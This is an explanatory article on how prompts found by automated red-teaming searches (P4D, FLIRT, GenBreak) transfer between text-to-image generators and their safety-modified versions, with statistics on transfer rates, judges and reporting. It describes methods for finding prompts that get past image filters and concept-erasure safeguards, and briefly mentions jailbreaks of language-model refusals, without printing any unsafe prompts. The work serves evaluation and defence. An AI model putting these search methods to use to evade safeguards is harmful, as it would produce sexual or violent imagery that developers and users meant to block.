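# Transfer of automatically found unsafe prompts between text-to-image models

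## How text-to-image systems work and how unsafe prompts are found automatically

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion is the best-known open model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E are closed, and people can use them only through their owners' services. Text-to-image models learn from very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the web, which include sexual and violent pictures. The models can therefore produce such pictures too, so developers add safeguards to prevent it.

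Since about 2023, researchers have written programs that automatically search for prompts that still make a generator produce sexual, violent or hateful images. A developer can run such a search on its own model before release and fix the problems it finds, a practice called red teaming. Prompts found on one generator, the source model, often also work on another, the target model. The transfer rate is the share of prompts successful on the source model that also produce an unsafe image on the target model.

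Prompts could transfer between generators for several reasons. The generators may use the same text encoder, the network that turns words into numbers, or they may have learned from the same images. A prompt may also describe an unsafe picture so well that any competent generator draws it, in which case a high transfer rate would not be evidence of a shared defect. Distinguishing between these explanations requires some knowledge of which parts the generators share.

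### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design from Rombach and colleagues' *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A tokeniser first splits the prompt into tokens (short words, or fragments of longer ones) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A text encoder then turns the tokens into a sequence of vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses the text encoder from CLIP, a pair of text and image networks that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The developers used this encoder as already trained and did not train it further, according to the model card, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4*. Any other generator with the same encoder gets exactly the same vectors for the same prompt. The image it then produces depends on the next component.

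That component is the denoiser, which turns random noise into an image step by step under the guidance of the text vectors. During training, the program takes a real image, mixes in a known amount of noise, and asks the denoiser to predict that noise. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, write the objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert^2$$

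where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy image at step $t$, $c$ the text vectors and $\epsilon_\theta$ the denoiser's prediction. To make a new picture the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, in 25 steps in the experiments of Chin and colleagues. The text enters through cross-attention layers, which let each region of the emerging picture draw on the vectors of the tokens that bear on it. A different starting noise gives a different picture, so the same prompt can yield an unsafe image on one attempt and a harmless one on the next.

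One refinement matters for the safety methods below. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 left out the text in 10 per cent of training cases, according to their page on the version 1 models, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*, so the denoiser can also work without a prompt. At each step of generation it makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty text $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

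$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)]$$

The factor $s$, the guidance scale, is often 7.5. A larger value ties the picture more tightly to the prompt.

All of this happens in a compressed space. An autoencoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight and keeps four numbers per position, according to DeepInfra's copy of the model card, *Stable Diffusion v1-4*. A 512 by 512 pixel image thus becomes a 64 by 64 grid, with 48 times fewer numbers to process. After denoising, the autoencoder's decoder expands the grid into pixels.

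Developers can add two filters to this chain, one that checks the prompt before generation and one that checks the image afterwards. Stable Diffusion comes with an image filter. *FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes how it compares the CLIP vector of the finished picture with those of a set of unsafe topics and withholds the picture if the similarity passes a threshold. Anyone who runs an open model can switch this filter off, and researchers usually do. An unsafe image from an open model is then evidence about the generator alone, whereas a commercial service may refuse because of a filter, in which case the refusal does not show what the generator would have drawn.

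### Which parts the generators share

Experiments on transfer repeatedly use the same few open models. The newer models' encoders are easy to identify because a user has to load them to run the model, but the training images can't be identified from the released files.

| Generator | Text encoder | What is publicly known of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B (en), the English-captioned part of the web collection LAION-5B, and subsets of it |
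| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | Subsets of LAION-5B, with a filter against explicit images that the developers relaxed towards the end |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | An internal dataset of Stability AI, without an itemised list |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG and T5-XXL | Filtered public images and synthetic data, without a named collection |
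| FLUX.1 | CLIP ViT-L and T5-XXL | Not disclosed |

OpenCLIP is a reimplementation of CLIP by LAION, the non-profit group that also assembled the image collections. The letters after "ViT" indicate the size of the network. T5 is a Google language model trained only on text. Models can share an encoder to different degrees. CLIP ViT-L occurs in four of the five rows, but XL pairs it with a larger encoder, and in FLUX it supplies only one summary vector for the whole prompt, while T5 supplies a vector for each token.

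Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 are the most useful pair for separating the explanations. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) announced a "brand new text encoder" for version 2, so the two generators share no encoder, yet both learned from LAION images. The comparison is imperfect because the developers filtered those images differently. For version 2 they ran LAION's detector of explicit content over the images and set the limit at an unsafe score of 0.1, which the copy of the model card in Microsoft's *Stable Diffusion 2-1* describes as conservative. They then trained 2.1 for 55,000 further steps at that limit and another 155,000 at a limit of 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card*. A limit of 0.98 removes only images that the detector scores as almost certainly explicit. It would therefore be wrong to assume that 2.1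 saw no explicit images or that it saw as many as 1.4 did.

The developers' page on the version 1 models has two conflicting entries for version 1.4, one listing 195,000 steps on a set named "laion-improved-aesthetics" and the other 225,000 steps on "laion-aesthetics v2 5+". Copies of the model's card agree with the second. The discrepancy matters little here because both sets were selected for visual appeal from the same LAION data. On the Hugging Face card for a sibling model, *Stable Diffusion v1-1*, the developers warn that LAION-5B contains adult material and that the model needs additional safety mechanisms before it is used in a product.

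Most of the table would be blank for commercial generators. Amazon's technical report on the Nova models (Amazon, 2025) is fairly open about the image generator Nova Canvas, and describes the same chain of text encoder, denoiser and decoder. But its description of the architecture does not name the encoder, and it identifies the training data only by four broad categories: licensed, proprietary, open-source and publicly available. Amazon also runs moderation models on inputs and outputs. Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Midjourney do not release the weights of their commercial image generators or lists of the images used to train them.

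Some commercial services keep only their safety mechanisms secret. *GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them, leonardo.ai and fal.ai, which offer versions of FLUX.1 with public weights. A prompt that fails there has failed against a known generator with an unknown filter, which is a different finding from a failure against DALL·E 3, where both are unknown.

### Generators that developers have modified for safety

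Unlike filters, which leave the generator unchanged, a second group of safeguards acts inside the chain so that the generator itself avoids certain kinds of content. The transfer experiments include five of these safety-modified models, which differ in the component they act on.

The simplest method uses a negative prompt and does not change the weights of any network. In the guidance formula above, the developer replaces the empty text $\varnothing$ with a description of the unwanted content, so the exaggeration that pulls the picture towards the user's prompt also pushes it away from that description.

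Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), by Schramowski and colleagues, also leaves all the weights of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, denoiser and decoder unchanged. At each step, the denoiser makes a third prediction, for a fixed text that lists unsafe concepts, and the program subtracts a correction wherever the picture is moving towards those concepts. SLD has four settings (weak, medium, strong and max), which differ in how early the correction starts and how strong it is. At max, it starts from the first step.

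ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), by Gandikota and colleagues, retrains part of the denoiser. The training target is the prediction that a frozen copy of the original denoiser would make if guidance pushed it away from the concept. After enough steps, the retrained denoiser makes that prediction without guidance when a prompt names the concept. The text encoder and decoder stay the same. Receler also changes the denoiser and keeps the text encoder, but it adds small new modules and freezes the original weights. Its training includes prompts that a search has optimised to bring the concept back. AdvUnlearn also trains against such prompts, but it changes the text encoder and leaves the denoiser alone.

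This list limits what some experiments can prove. Mehrabi and colleagues tested five settings of one set of weights: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the four strengths of SLD. These models share an encoder, a denoiser and all their training data, so a high transfer rate among them fits every explanation equally well. Chin and colleagues tested slightly more varied models. They built ESD and SLD on version 1.4 but the negative-prompt model on version 2.0, which has the OpenCLIP encoder, so any transfer between it and the others is between different encoders.

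### Deciding which images are unsafe

A search that tries thousands of prompts needs a classifier to label each image as safe or unsafe. Most work on transfer relies on two classifiers, NudeNet and Q16. NudeNet is an open-source nudity detector. Q16, which is built on CLIP's image network, covers a wider range of content, including violence, self-harm and hateful imagery. It is named after question 16 in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks about content that "if viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety".

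Researchers combine NudeNet and Q16 in different ways. Mehrabi and colleagues counted an image as unsafe if either classifier flagged it. Chin and colleagues used NudeNet for nudity, with a threshold of 0.45, and Q16 for everything else. They generated three images per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any was unsafe. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of up to three classifiers, including NudeNet for nudity. Success rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

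Mehrabi and colleagues tested how much classifier errors matter by flipping a random 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the classifiers' verdicts and running the search again. The best version of the search still succeeded with 89.0 per cent of prompts when 5 per cent of verdicts were flipped, and with 77.6 per cent when 20 per cent were flipped. This answers the worry about random errors, but not the more serious worry that a classifier may be wrong about the same sort of harmless picture every time. A search that aims for high scores will drift towards such pictures, and if the researchers then use the same classifier on the target model, they may count a prompt as a successful transfer when its pictures are harmless.

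### Three kinds of search

**Gradient search (P4D).** Prompting4Debugging, P4D for short, is the method of Chin and colleagues. It needs two generators, an ordinary one and a safety-modified one, and access to the inside of both. The starting point is a prompt $P$ that yields an unsafe image on the ordinary model and a safe one on the modified model. The search then looks for a new prompt $P^*$ that minimises

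$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, P, t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, P^*, t) \rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the ordinary denoiser and $\theta'$ for the modified one. In words, given $P^*$ the modified model should predict the same noise that the ordinary model predicts given $P$. If the predictions agree at every step, so will the pictures. The gradient of this quantity shows in which direction to change the tokens, and the weights of both models stay fixed throughout. The result is a token-string prompt, a sequence of word fragments that people often cannot read. One variant, P4D-N, writes the whole string from scratch. The other, P4D-K, keeps the words of the original prompt and adds tokens to them.

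On nudity, P4D-N succeeded with 50.65 per cent of the starting prompts against ESD and 25.67 per cent against SLD at max strength. Chin and colleagues also tried unoptimised random strings of the same length. These succeeded 0.95 per cent of the time against ESD, 8.21 per cent against SLD-max and 10.55 per cent against SLD-strong. So even meaningless prompts produce flagged images noticeably often on the SLD models, at least when the judge checks three images per prompt. This background rate could account for part of any transfer rate measured on those models.

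For SLD and the negative prompt, Chin and colleagues also tried switching the safety guidance off during the search and on again for the test. This improved the search's results, raising P4D-N's success against SLD-max from 25.67 to 40.98 per cent. They conclude that the guidance had made weak points harder for the search to find without removing them. They kept this arrangement for their later studies, including the one on transfer. The gradients for the two SLD versions therefore came, in effect, from plain Stable Diffusion 1.4, although the results appear under the name of the safety-modified model.

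**Feedback loop (FLIRT).** The method of Mehrabi and colleagues needs far less access, only the images that the generator returns. A language model receives a few example prompts, which people wrote, and produces a new one in the same vein. The generator draws it, Q16 and NudeNet score the image, and if the image is unsafe the new prompt can take the place of one of the examples. The language model's own weights never change; it improves because its examples do. In the most effective version, which the authors call scoring, the loop keeps whichever set of $m$ examples has the highest total

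$$O = \sum_{l=1}^{m} \big[\text{NudeNet}(x_l) + \text{Q16}(x_l)\big]$$

with each term the probability that the image from prompt $x_l$ is unsafe. Since a language model writes them, the results are plain-language prompts that a person can read.

Over 1,000 rounds, averaged over three sets of starting examples, 85.2 per cent of the prompts succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 41.0 per cent on SLD-max. An earlier method without the loop, by Perez and colleagues, achieved 33.6 and 14.1 per cent. The high success rates came with repetition, because the language model keeps reusing what works. Only 57.1 per cent of the scoring version's prompts were distinct on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and only 30.8 per cent on SLD-medium, where the success rate reached 90.8 per cent. Mehrabi and colleagues took the prompts for their transfer test from this same version, and a thousand prompts with so many duplicates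 provide much less information than a thousand distinct ones would.

**Reinforcement learning (GenBreak).** Wang and colleagues changed the weights of the language model itself, a small one from Meta's Llama family. They first trained it on example prompts, then had it write prompts for an open generator and gave each attempt a reward. The reward was higher if the classifiers rated the image as strongly unsafe, if the attempt also passed the filters that the researchers had placed around the generator, and if the prompt and image differed from recent ones. Updates to the weights made high-reward prompts more likely. The source models were Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and the researchers trained a separate language model for each generator and each type of content.

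GenBreak doesn't need the generator's weights or gradients, but it does need the image, even when a filter blocks the request, because it learns from a score computed on that image. Anyone running an open model can get the blocked images, and so can the company behind a closed model. An outsider whose prompt is refused by a commercial service learns only that it was refused. Outsiders can't use P4D either, because it needs the denoiser's gradients.

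### Why researchers search on one model and test on another

Automatic searches take many steps or attempts, which is another reason, besides access, to run them on a downloaded model. Chin and colleagues used 3,000 gradient steps for each prompt. To gather training examples before any reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues ran 500 starting prompts through 20 rounds each for every type of content, or 10,000 attempts per type. On a downloaded model this takes only computing time, but a commercial service charges for every attempt and may well close the account of a customer who submits thousands of unsafe requests.

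A company can avoid the problem by searching its own generator. Amazon, for example, adapted FLIRT to test its Nova models. Independent testers, regulators and academics mostly can't search a closed service this way, but they can search an open model for as long as they like and then try a small sample of the successful prompts, once each, on the closed service. How much this test reveals about the closed service depends on how often prompts transfer and why. If they transfer because of a component that the open model shares with related models, a service with different components might pass the test and still have weaknesses that no search of the open model would find.

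## What a transfer rate measures

Suppose that a search on Stable Diffusion 2.1 finds 200 prompts that yield an unsafe image there, and that a tester then tries the same 200 prompts on a second generator. If 80 of them yield an unsafe image on the second generator, the transfer rate is 40 per cent. It is a conditional probability,

$$T = P(\text{unsafe on target} \mid \text{succeeded on source})$$

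which the tester estimates by dividing 80 by 200. Prompts that failed on the source model don't enter the calculation, because the tester never tries them on the target.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined success rates of this kind for language models. They distinguish direct attacks, where the tester builds the prompts on the system being tested, from transfer attacks, where the tester builds them on a different system. They treat every success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the measurements estimate them without much bias, and that published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Their examples involve text, but the same arithmetic applies to images.

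### Two rates that resemble it

A transfer rate differs from the success rate of a new search on the target. When Mehrabi and colleagues ran their search directly on SLD-max, 41.0 per cent of its prompts succeeded. The denominator includes every prompt the search generated, and the search could adjust to SLD-max as it ran. The denominator of a transfer rate into SLD-max includes only prompts that already worked on another model, and these are used without adjustment. Selecting prompts that already worked raises the transfer rate, while the lack of adjustment lowers it, so the transfer rate can be higher or lower than the direct search's success rate.

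The transfer rate should also be distinguished from the baseline, which is the share of unsafe images that the target produces from ordinary prompts. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained seven versions of one generator on different image collections and gave each version 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones. Their judge was LlavaGuard, a model that rates images against a written safety policy. It flagged 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of the images from harmless prompts, which they consider no more than the classifier's noise, and 18.3 to 29.2 per cent of those from adversarial prompts. *InGuard* (2026) reports similar baselines for five recent open models, where the judge flagged 0.03 to 3.20 per cent of images from prompts outside each risk category. Some of those images may have been unsafe, so the figures are not the judge's error rates.

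Almost any transfer rate looks high next to the 1 or 2 per cent for ordinary prompts, which are too easy a comparison because a search for violent pictures mostly tries prompts about violence. In the *InGuard* test, prompts in the gore category produced flagged images 72 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and prompts in the pornography category did so 31 to 77 per cent of the time. A search that returned such prompts could show a high transfer rate without having discovered anything about either model. A fairer baseline is the target model's rate on all the candidate prompts the search considered, or on plain requests for the same content.

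### Selection and the repeat rate

The picture depends on the starting noise, so each prompt has some probability of success on a given model. A search usually keeps a prompt after one success, and some of those successes are luck.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 candidate prompts, half produce an unsafe image with probability 0.9 per image and half with probability 0.2. A researcher generates one image from each prompt and keeps the prompts whose image is unsafe. That leaves about 450 of the 500 strong prompts and 100 of the 500 weak ones. The researcher then generates a second image from each remaining prompt, on the same model but with fresh noise. About 405 of the strong prompts and 20 of the weak ones succeed again, which is 425 out of 550, or 77 per cent.

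When the prompts were rerun on the unchanged source model, 77 per cent produced unsafe images again. This is the repeat rate, and a transfer rate of 77 per cent on another model would therefore show no loss. Because nearly a quarter of the prompts failed even on the source model, a shortfall of that size from 100 per cent is not evidence that the prompts depend on some peculiarity of that model.

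The general formula is short. If $p$ is a prompt's probability of success on the source model and $E$ denotes the average over all candidates, the repeat rate is

$$R = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

because a prompt gets into the kept set with probability $p$ and then succeeds again with probability $p$. In the example, $E[p^2]$ is 0.425 and $E[p]$ is 0.55. For a target on which the same prompt succeeds with probability $q$, the second $p$ becomes a $q$:

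$$T = \frac{E[pq]}{E[p]} = E[q] + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,q)}{E[p]}$$

$E[q]$ is the target's average rate on all the candidates. The covariance term is positive when prompts that work well on the source also tend to work well on the target. Only the covariance term is evidence that the two models share something beyond a general tendency to draw what the candidates describe.

The same transfer rate can therefore arise in very different ways. A target that draws an unsafe image from any of the 1,000 candidates with probability 0.77, whether the prompt is strong or weak, also has a transfer rate of 77 per cent, but the covariance is zero and success on the source doesn't predict success on the target. The tester can tell the two cases apart by also trying the 450 discarded prompts. If the target behaves exactly like the source, about 28 per cent of the discarded prompts will succeed on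 it, against 77 per cent of the kept ones. On a target of the second kind, both groups will succeed at the same rate.

Chin and colleagues measured something close to a repeat rate for P4D, their gradient search. They ran each prompt the search had found with ten new random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting noise) and counted how many gave an unsafe image on the same model. Nearly all ten did on SLD-max and SLD-strong, while the average was a little over seven on ESD and on the model with a negative prompt. The repeat rate therefore varies between models even when the search method is the same. A transfer rate of 60 per cent would be a drop from somewhere above 70 per cent for prompts found on ESD, but from almost 100 per cent for prompts found on SLD-max.

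The repeat rate is an upper limit on the transfer rate only when the target is no more likely to produce unsafe images than the source. If the source has safety modifications and the target does not, $q$ may well exceed $p$ for most prompts, and the transfer rate can then be higher than the repeat rate.

Researchers often present transfer results as a grid, with source models down the side and target models along the top. In Mehrabi and colleagues' grid, every cell on the diagonal, where source and target are the same model, contains 100.0 because each row uses only prompts that had already succeeded on its source model. Rerunning those prompts with the original seed would also give 100 per cent, since the same model, prompt, settings and seed reproduce the same picture. The diagonal would be informative only if the researchers reran the prompts with new seeds, in which case it would show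 repeat rates.

### Services that filter

On a commercial service, a prompt can fail because the service blocked it or because the generator drew something harmless. The probability of an unsafe result is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{returned and unsafe}) = P(\text{returned}) \times P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{returned})$$

The toxic bypass rate is the bypass rate multiplied by the rate at which the generator complies with prompts that pass the filter. Wang and colleagues obtained toxic bypass rates of 70, 47 and 30 per cent for nudity with one attempt per prompt. The 30 per cent rate could result from a filter that blocks 70 per cent of the prompts and a generator that always complies with the rest, or from a filter that blocks none and a generator that complies 30 per cent of the time.

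An outsider who knows both factors still can't tell how often the generator produces unsafe images. Suppose that a service's generator produces 80 unsafe images and 20 harmless ones from 100 transferred prompts, and that an image filter blocks 60 of the unsafe ones. The tester receives 40 images, of which 20 are unsafe. The bypass rate is 40 per cent, half of the returned images are unsafe, and the toxic bypass rate is 20 per cent, although the generator produced an unsafe image from 80 per cent of the prompts. The 20 per cent figure is the one that matters to a user of the service, but judging whether two generators share a weakness requires the 80 per cent figure, which only the company can see.

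### Counting rules

Researchers who generate several images per prompt can count in two ways. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives formulas for both and applies them to 4,703 benchmark prompts with ten images each. With $N$ prompts, $K$ images per prompt, and $b_{i,k}$ equal to 1 if the judge flags image $k$ of prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, they are

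$$R_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_{i,k} \qquad R_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{k}\, b_{i,k}$$

The per-image rate is the share of all images that are unsafe. The per-prompt rate is the share of prompts with at least one unsafe image among the $K$ generated from each, and it cannot fall as $K$ grows. If each image from a prompt is independently unsafe with probability $p$, at least one of the $K$ is unsafe with probability $1-(1-p)^K$.

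Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which the number of attempts alone could have decided the outcome. One method for getting past a language model's refusals had a success rate of 89 per cent and its rival 31 per cent, but the first was allowed 392 responses per request and the second only one. A request that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The researchers also sent unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses vary a great deal, and 83 per cent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 purpose-built methods had a published rate of 88 per cent on that model. The two rates are only roughly comparable because the judges were not identical, but they suggest that repeated attempts accounted for much of the success credited to the methods' design.

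For transfer rates the rule matters twice, once when the researcher decides which prompts to keep and again when testing them on the target. The 1,000 prompts of the earlier example give four different repeat rates under four combinations of rules, all on one unchanged model:

| The researcher keeps a prompt if | Success on retest with one image | Success on retest with at least one of three images |
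|---|---|---|
| its only image is unsafe | 77% | 91% |
| at least one of three images is unsafe | 67% | 83% |

Keeping prompts that succeed in at least one of three images retains more weak prompts, which lowers the transfer rate measured later. Generating three images per prompt in the transfer test raises it. These choices alone could make the rates in two studies of the same pair of generators differ by 24 percentage points.

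Repeated prompts, which are common in FLIRT's output, also distort the transfer rate. Suppose 60 of 100 successful prompts are copies of one prompt that transfers, and 10 of the other 40, all distinct, transfer too. The transfer rate is 70 per cent if every entry counts, but 27 per cent (11 of 41) if each distinct prompt counts once. Both figures are correct, but the first mostly reflects a single prompt. Removing exact copies does not fully solve the problem, because two prompts that differ by one adjective will usually succeed or fail together.

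Duplicates also make a sample look larger than it is. If 30 of 100 independent prompts succeed on the target, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 22 to 40 per cent. With 300 successes out of 1,000, it narrows to about 27 to 33 per cent. But if the 1,000 prompts are really 100 groups of ten near-copies, the appropriate interval is much closer to the one for 100 independent prompts.

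If two generators are each tested with 100 prompts, transfer rates of 30 and 40 per cent could easily differ by chance. Using the same prompts on both helps, because the researcher can then look only at the prompts that transfer to only one of them.

### How much depends on the judge

In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) tested several judges on the output of the same searches, which shows how far the choice of judge can change a result. The searches used AdvPIE, in which a language model revises harmless-looking prompts in response to a judge's feedback. The reported success rates are for direct search, not transfer, and are relevant here only because any transfer rate depends on a judge in the same way.

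The researchers started from 30 safe prompts in each of 11 categories of harmful content and ran 20 rounds of revision, generating three images per round. They counted a success when OpenAI's text filter accepted the prompt and the judge flagged at least one of the three images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, AdvPIE's success rate was 57.8 per cent with Gemma, an open Google model that can assess images, as the judge, 45.4 per cent with LlavaGuard, and 1.7 per cent with SafeSearch, Google's commercial image-moderation service. Gemma also supplied the feedback during the search, so its errors may have shaped the prompts.

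Much of the gap comes from different definitions of harm. SafeSearch covers mainly adult content and violence and flags cautiously, while the 11 categories cover much more. Still, a reader who saw only one of the three results would get a very different idea of the model depending on which one it was. The judges also rank the two models differently. Gemma and LlavaGuard gave FLUX.1-schnell higher rates (58.7 and 49.6 per cent) than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, while SafeSearch gave it a lower one (1.2 per cent).

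Human raters also disagreed. Three trained annotators rated 220 pairs of prompt and image for each search method on each model, after discussing examples to agree on a standard. For AdvPIE on FLUX, the success rate was 2 per cent if all three had to agree, 11 per cent by majority, and 37 per cent if one annotator was enough. In seven out of ten successes under the loosest rule, only one annotator had counted the pair as a success. The human and automatic figures are not directly comparable, because the annotators rated single images while the automatic judges had three chances to find an unsafe one. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap between the human majority's 11 per cent and Gemma's 58.7 per cent is due to the judge.

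Other results vary in how much they depend on the judge. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) compared several ways of having a language model write test prompts. One set of prompts had the highest success rate according to NudeNet (51.4 per cent) but the lowest according to both Q16 (12.5 per cent) and Stable Diffusion's own image filter (1.5 per cent). In the study by Friedrich and colleagues, four classifiers gave rates that differed about twofold on the same images, from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent for one model, but they ranked the main models in the same order. Those models were versions of a single generator, and their outputs probably looked much alike. Transfer studies often compare generators with quite different visual styles, so a judge could more easily make more errors on one generator's images than on another's.

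Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for a single test. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of unsafe outputs that the judge flags and FPR the share of safe outputs that it flags by mistake, the expected observed rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Two systems with the same $\alpha$ can have different observed rates even if the judge is equally accurate on both. For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 50 per cent for both systems, and the judge flags 76 per cent of unsafe and 16 per cent of safe outputs from the first, but 90 and 30 per cent from the second. The judge is then right about 80 per cent of the outputs of each system, but the observed rates are 46 and 60 per cent. To solve the formula for $\alpha$, a researcher therefore needs both of the judge's error rates for each target, not just its overall accuracy.

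In a transfer study, the judge's errors also affect which prompts are selected. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate prompts produce an unsafe image on the source model, and the judge flags 90 per cent of unsafe images and 10 per cent of safe ones. It flags 90 of the 100 and 90 of the other 900, so half of the prompts counted as successful never produced an unsafe image. If a careful person then judges the target model's images, the transfer rate will probably not be far above 50 per cent, even when the source and target are identical. If the search's own judge judges them instead, the false successes may also appear to transfer.

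### Why a low transfer rate does not show that the target is safe

A low transfer rate shows only that the target resists most of the prompts found on the source. In the formula above, $T$ is low whenever $q$ is low for the prompts with high $p$, whatever $q$ is for the others.

Adaptation makes a large difference to an attacker's success rate. When Ma and colleagues ran AdvPIE for longer on a safety-modified version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, its success rate rose over roughly the first 250 rounds and then levelled off. Testing each transferred prompt once misses this improvement, so the result is closer to what an attacker would achieve at first than to what they could achieve with patience. A prompt that succeeds on the target 2 per cent of the time will also usually fail in a single trial, but somebody who submits it 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe image.

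A transfer rate of zero is only limited evidence that a model is safe. If none of 100 independent prompts succeeds, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and that bound applies only to prompts of the kind the search produced. On a filtered service, zero may mean that the filter detects that style of prompt. It may also mean that the generator produces poor images. In the experiments of Friedrich and colleagues, the judge never flagged an image from the earliest saved versions of the models, because those versions still produced only noise.

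A claim that the target is safe needs a search on the target itself, thorough enough that it would probably find unsafe prompts if they existed. Transfer tests can much more easily show that the target is unsafe, because a few confirmed unsafe images prove that a weakness exists.

### What a transfer study should report

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define exactly what they are measuring, compare only rates that estimate comparable quantities, check that the requests are really harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each method. For transfer between image generators, the minimum is somewhat more specific:

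- the exact version of every source and target model, with its text encoder where known, and whether filters were on;
- the number of candidate prompts, how many succeeded on the source, and how many of those were distinct, with the rule for treating two prompts as the same;
- the number of images per prompt and the rule for success, both at selection and on the target, and whether the seeds were new;
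- the repeat rate on the source model with fresh noise;
- the target's success rate on candidates that failed on the source, and on plain requests for the same content;
- for a commercial service, the number of attempts, of returned images and of unsafe returned images;
- the judge used in the search and the judge used in the test, with error rates from a human check of a sample from each model;
- raw counts and a confidence interval for every rate.

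Most of this takes little extra work if researchers plan for it, since the repeat rate and the test of discarded prompts only require more images. Reconstructing it afterwards is much harder. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not detailed enough. A file with one line per image, listing the prompt's number, the model, the seed and each judge's verdict, would let other researchers recompute a transfer rate under any counting rule without seeing the prompts.

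## Transfer between safety-modified versions of one model

Many published transfer figures come from versions of a single generator. Researchers add different safeguards to Stable Diffusion 1.4, search one version for prompts that still produce unsafe images, and try those prompts on the other versions. The versions share most or all of their weights, so when a prompt fails on one of them, the safeguard is usually the reason. Researchers can therefore learn much more from these experiments about safeguards than about what two separately trained generators have in common.

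### Five strengths of guidance on the same weights

Mehrabi and colleagues used FLIRT's scoring version to find successful prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on each of the four settings of SLD, then ran each model's prompts on the other four models. Each search ran for 1,000 rounds and started from the same set of example prompts, the first of the three in their main experiments. A flag from either Q16 or NudeNet again counted as a success, with a threshold of 0.5. In the table below, rows are source models, columns are target models, and figures are transfer rates in per cent.

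| Found on | SD 1.4 | SLD-weak | SLD-medium | SLD-strong | SLD-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 100.0 | 93.8 | 84.6 | 72.1 | 54.7 |
| SLD-weak | 91.1 | 100.0 | 78.3 | 65.5 | 50.2 |
| SLD-medium | 97.3 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 74.9 | 55.8 |
| SLD-strong | 99.4 | 99.3 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |
| SLD-max | 86.7 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 62.7 | 100.0 |

The five "models" share all their weights and differ only in guidance, so the table is better read as showing how guidance affects prompts that already work. It contains no evidence about transfer to a generator with different weights. In the top row, the share of prompts that still work falls steadily as guidance gets stronger, to a little over half at the maximum setting.

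For the same reason, the table shows that prompts transfer more often when a safeguard is removed than when one is added. Prompts found on plain Stable Diffusion work on SLD-max 54.7 per cent of the time, while prompts found on SLD-max work on plain Stable Diffusion 86.7 per cent of the time, and those found on SLD-strong do so 99.4 per cent of the time.

But prompts that got past the maximum setting didn't always get past the weaker ones (bottom row). Only 62.7 per cent of the SLD-max prompts worked on SLD-strong, and 13.3 per cent failed with no guidance at all. Some of these failures may be due to luck with the starting noise. Others may be due to judge errors, which would make up a larger share of the successes on SLD-max because there were fewer real ones. With these starting examples, the direct search succeeded with 36.2 per cent of its prompts on SLD-max, against 93.2 per cent on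 plain Stable Diffusion. Without repeat rates, it's impossible to say how much each contributed.

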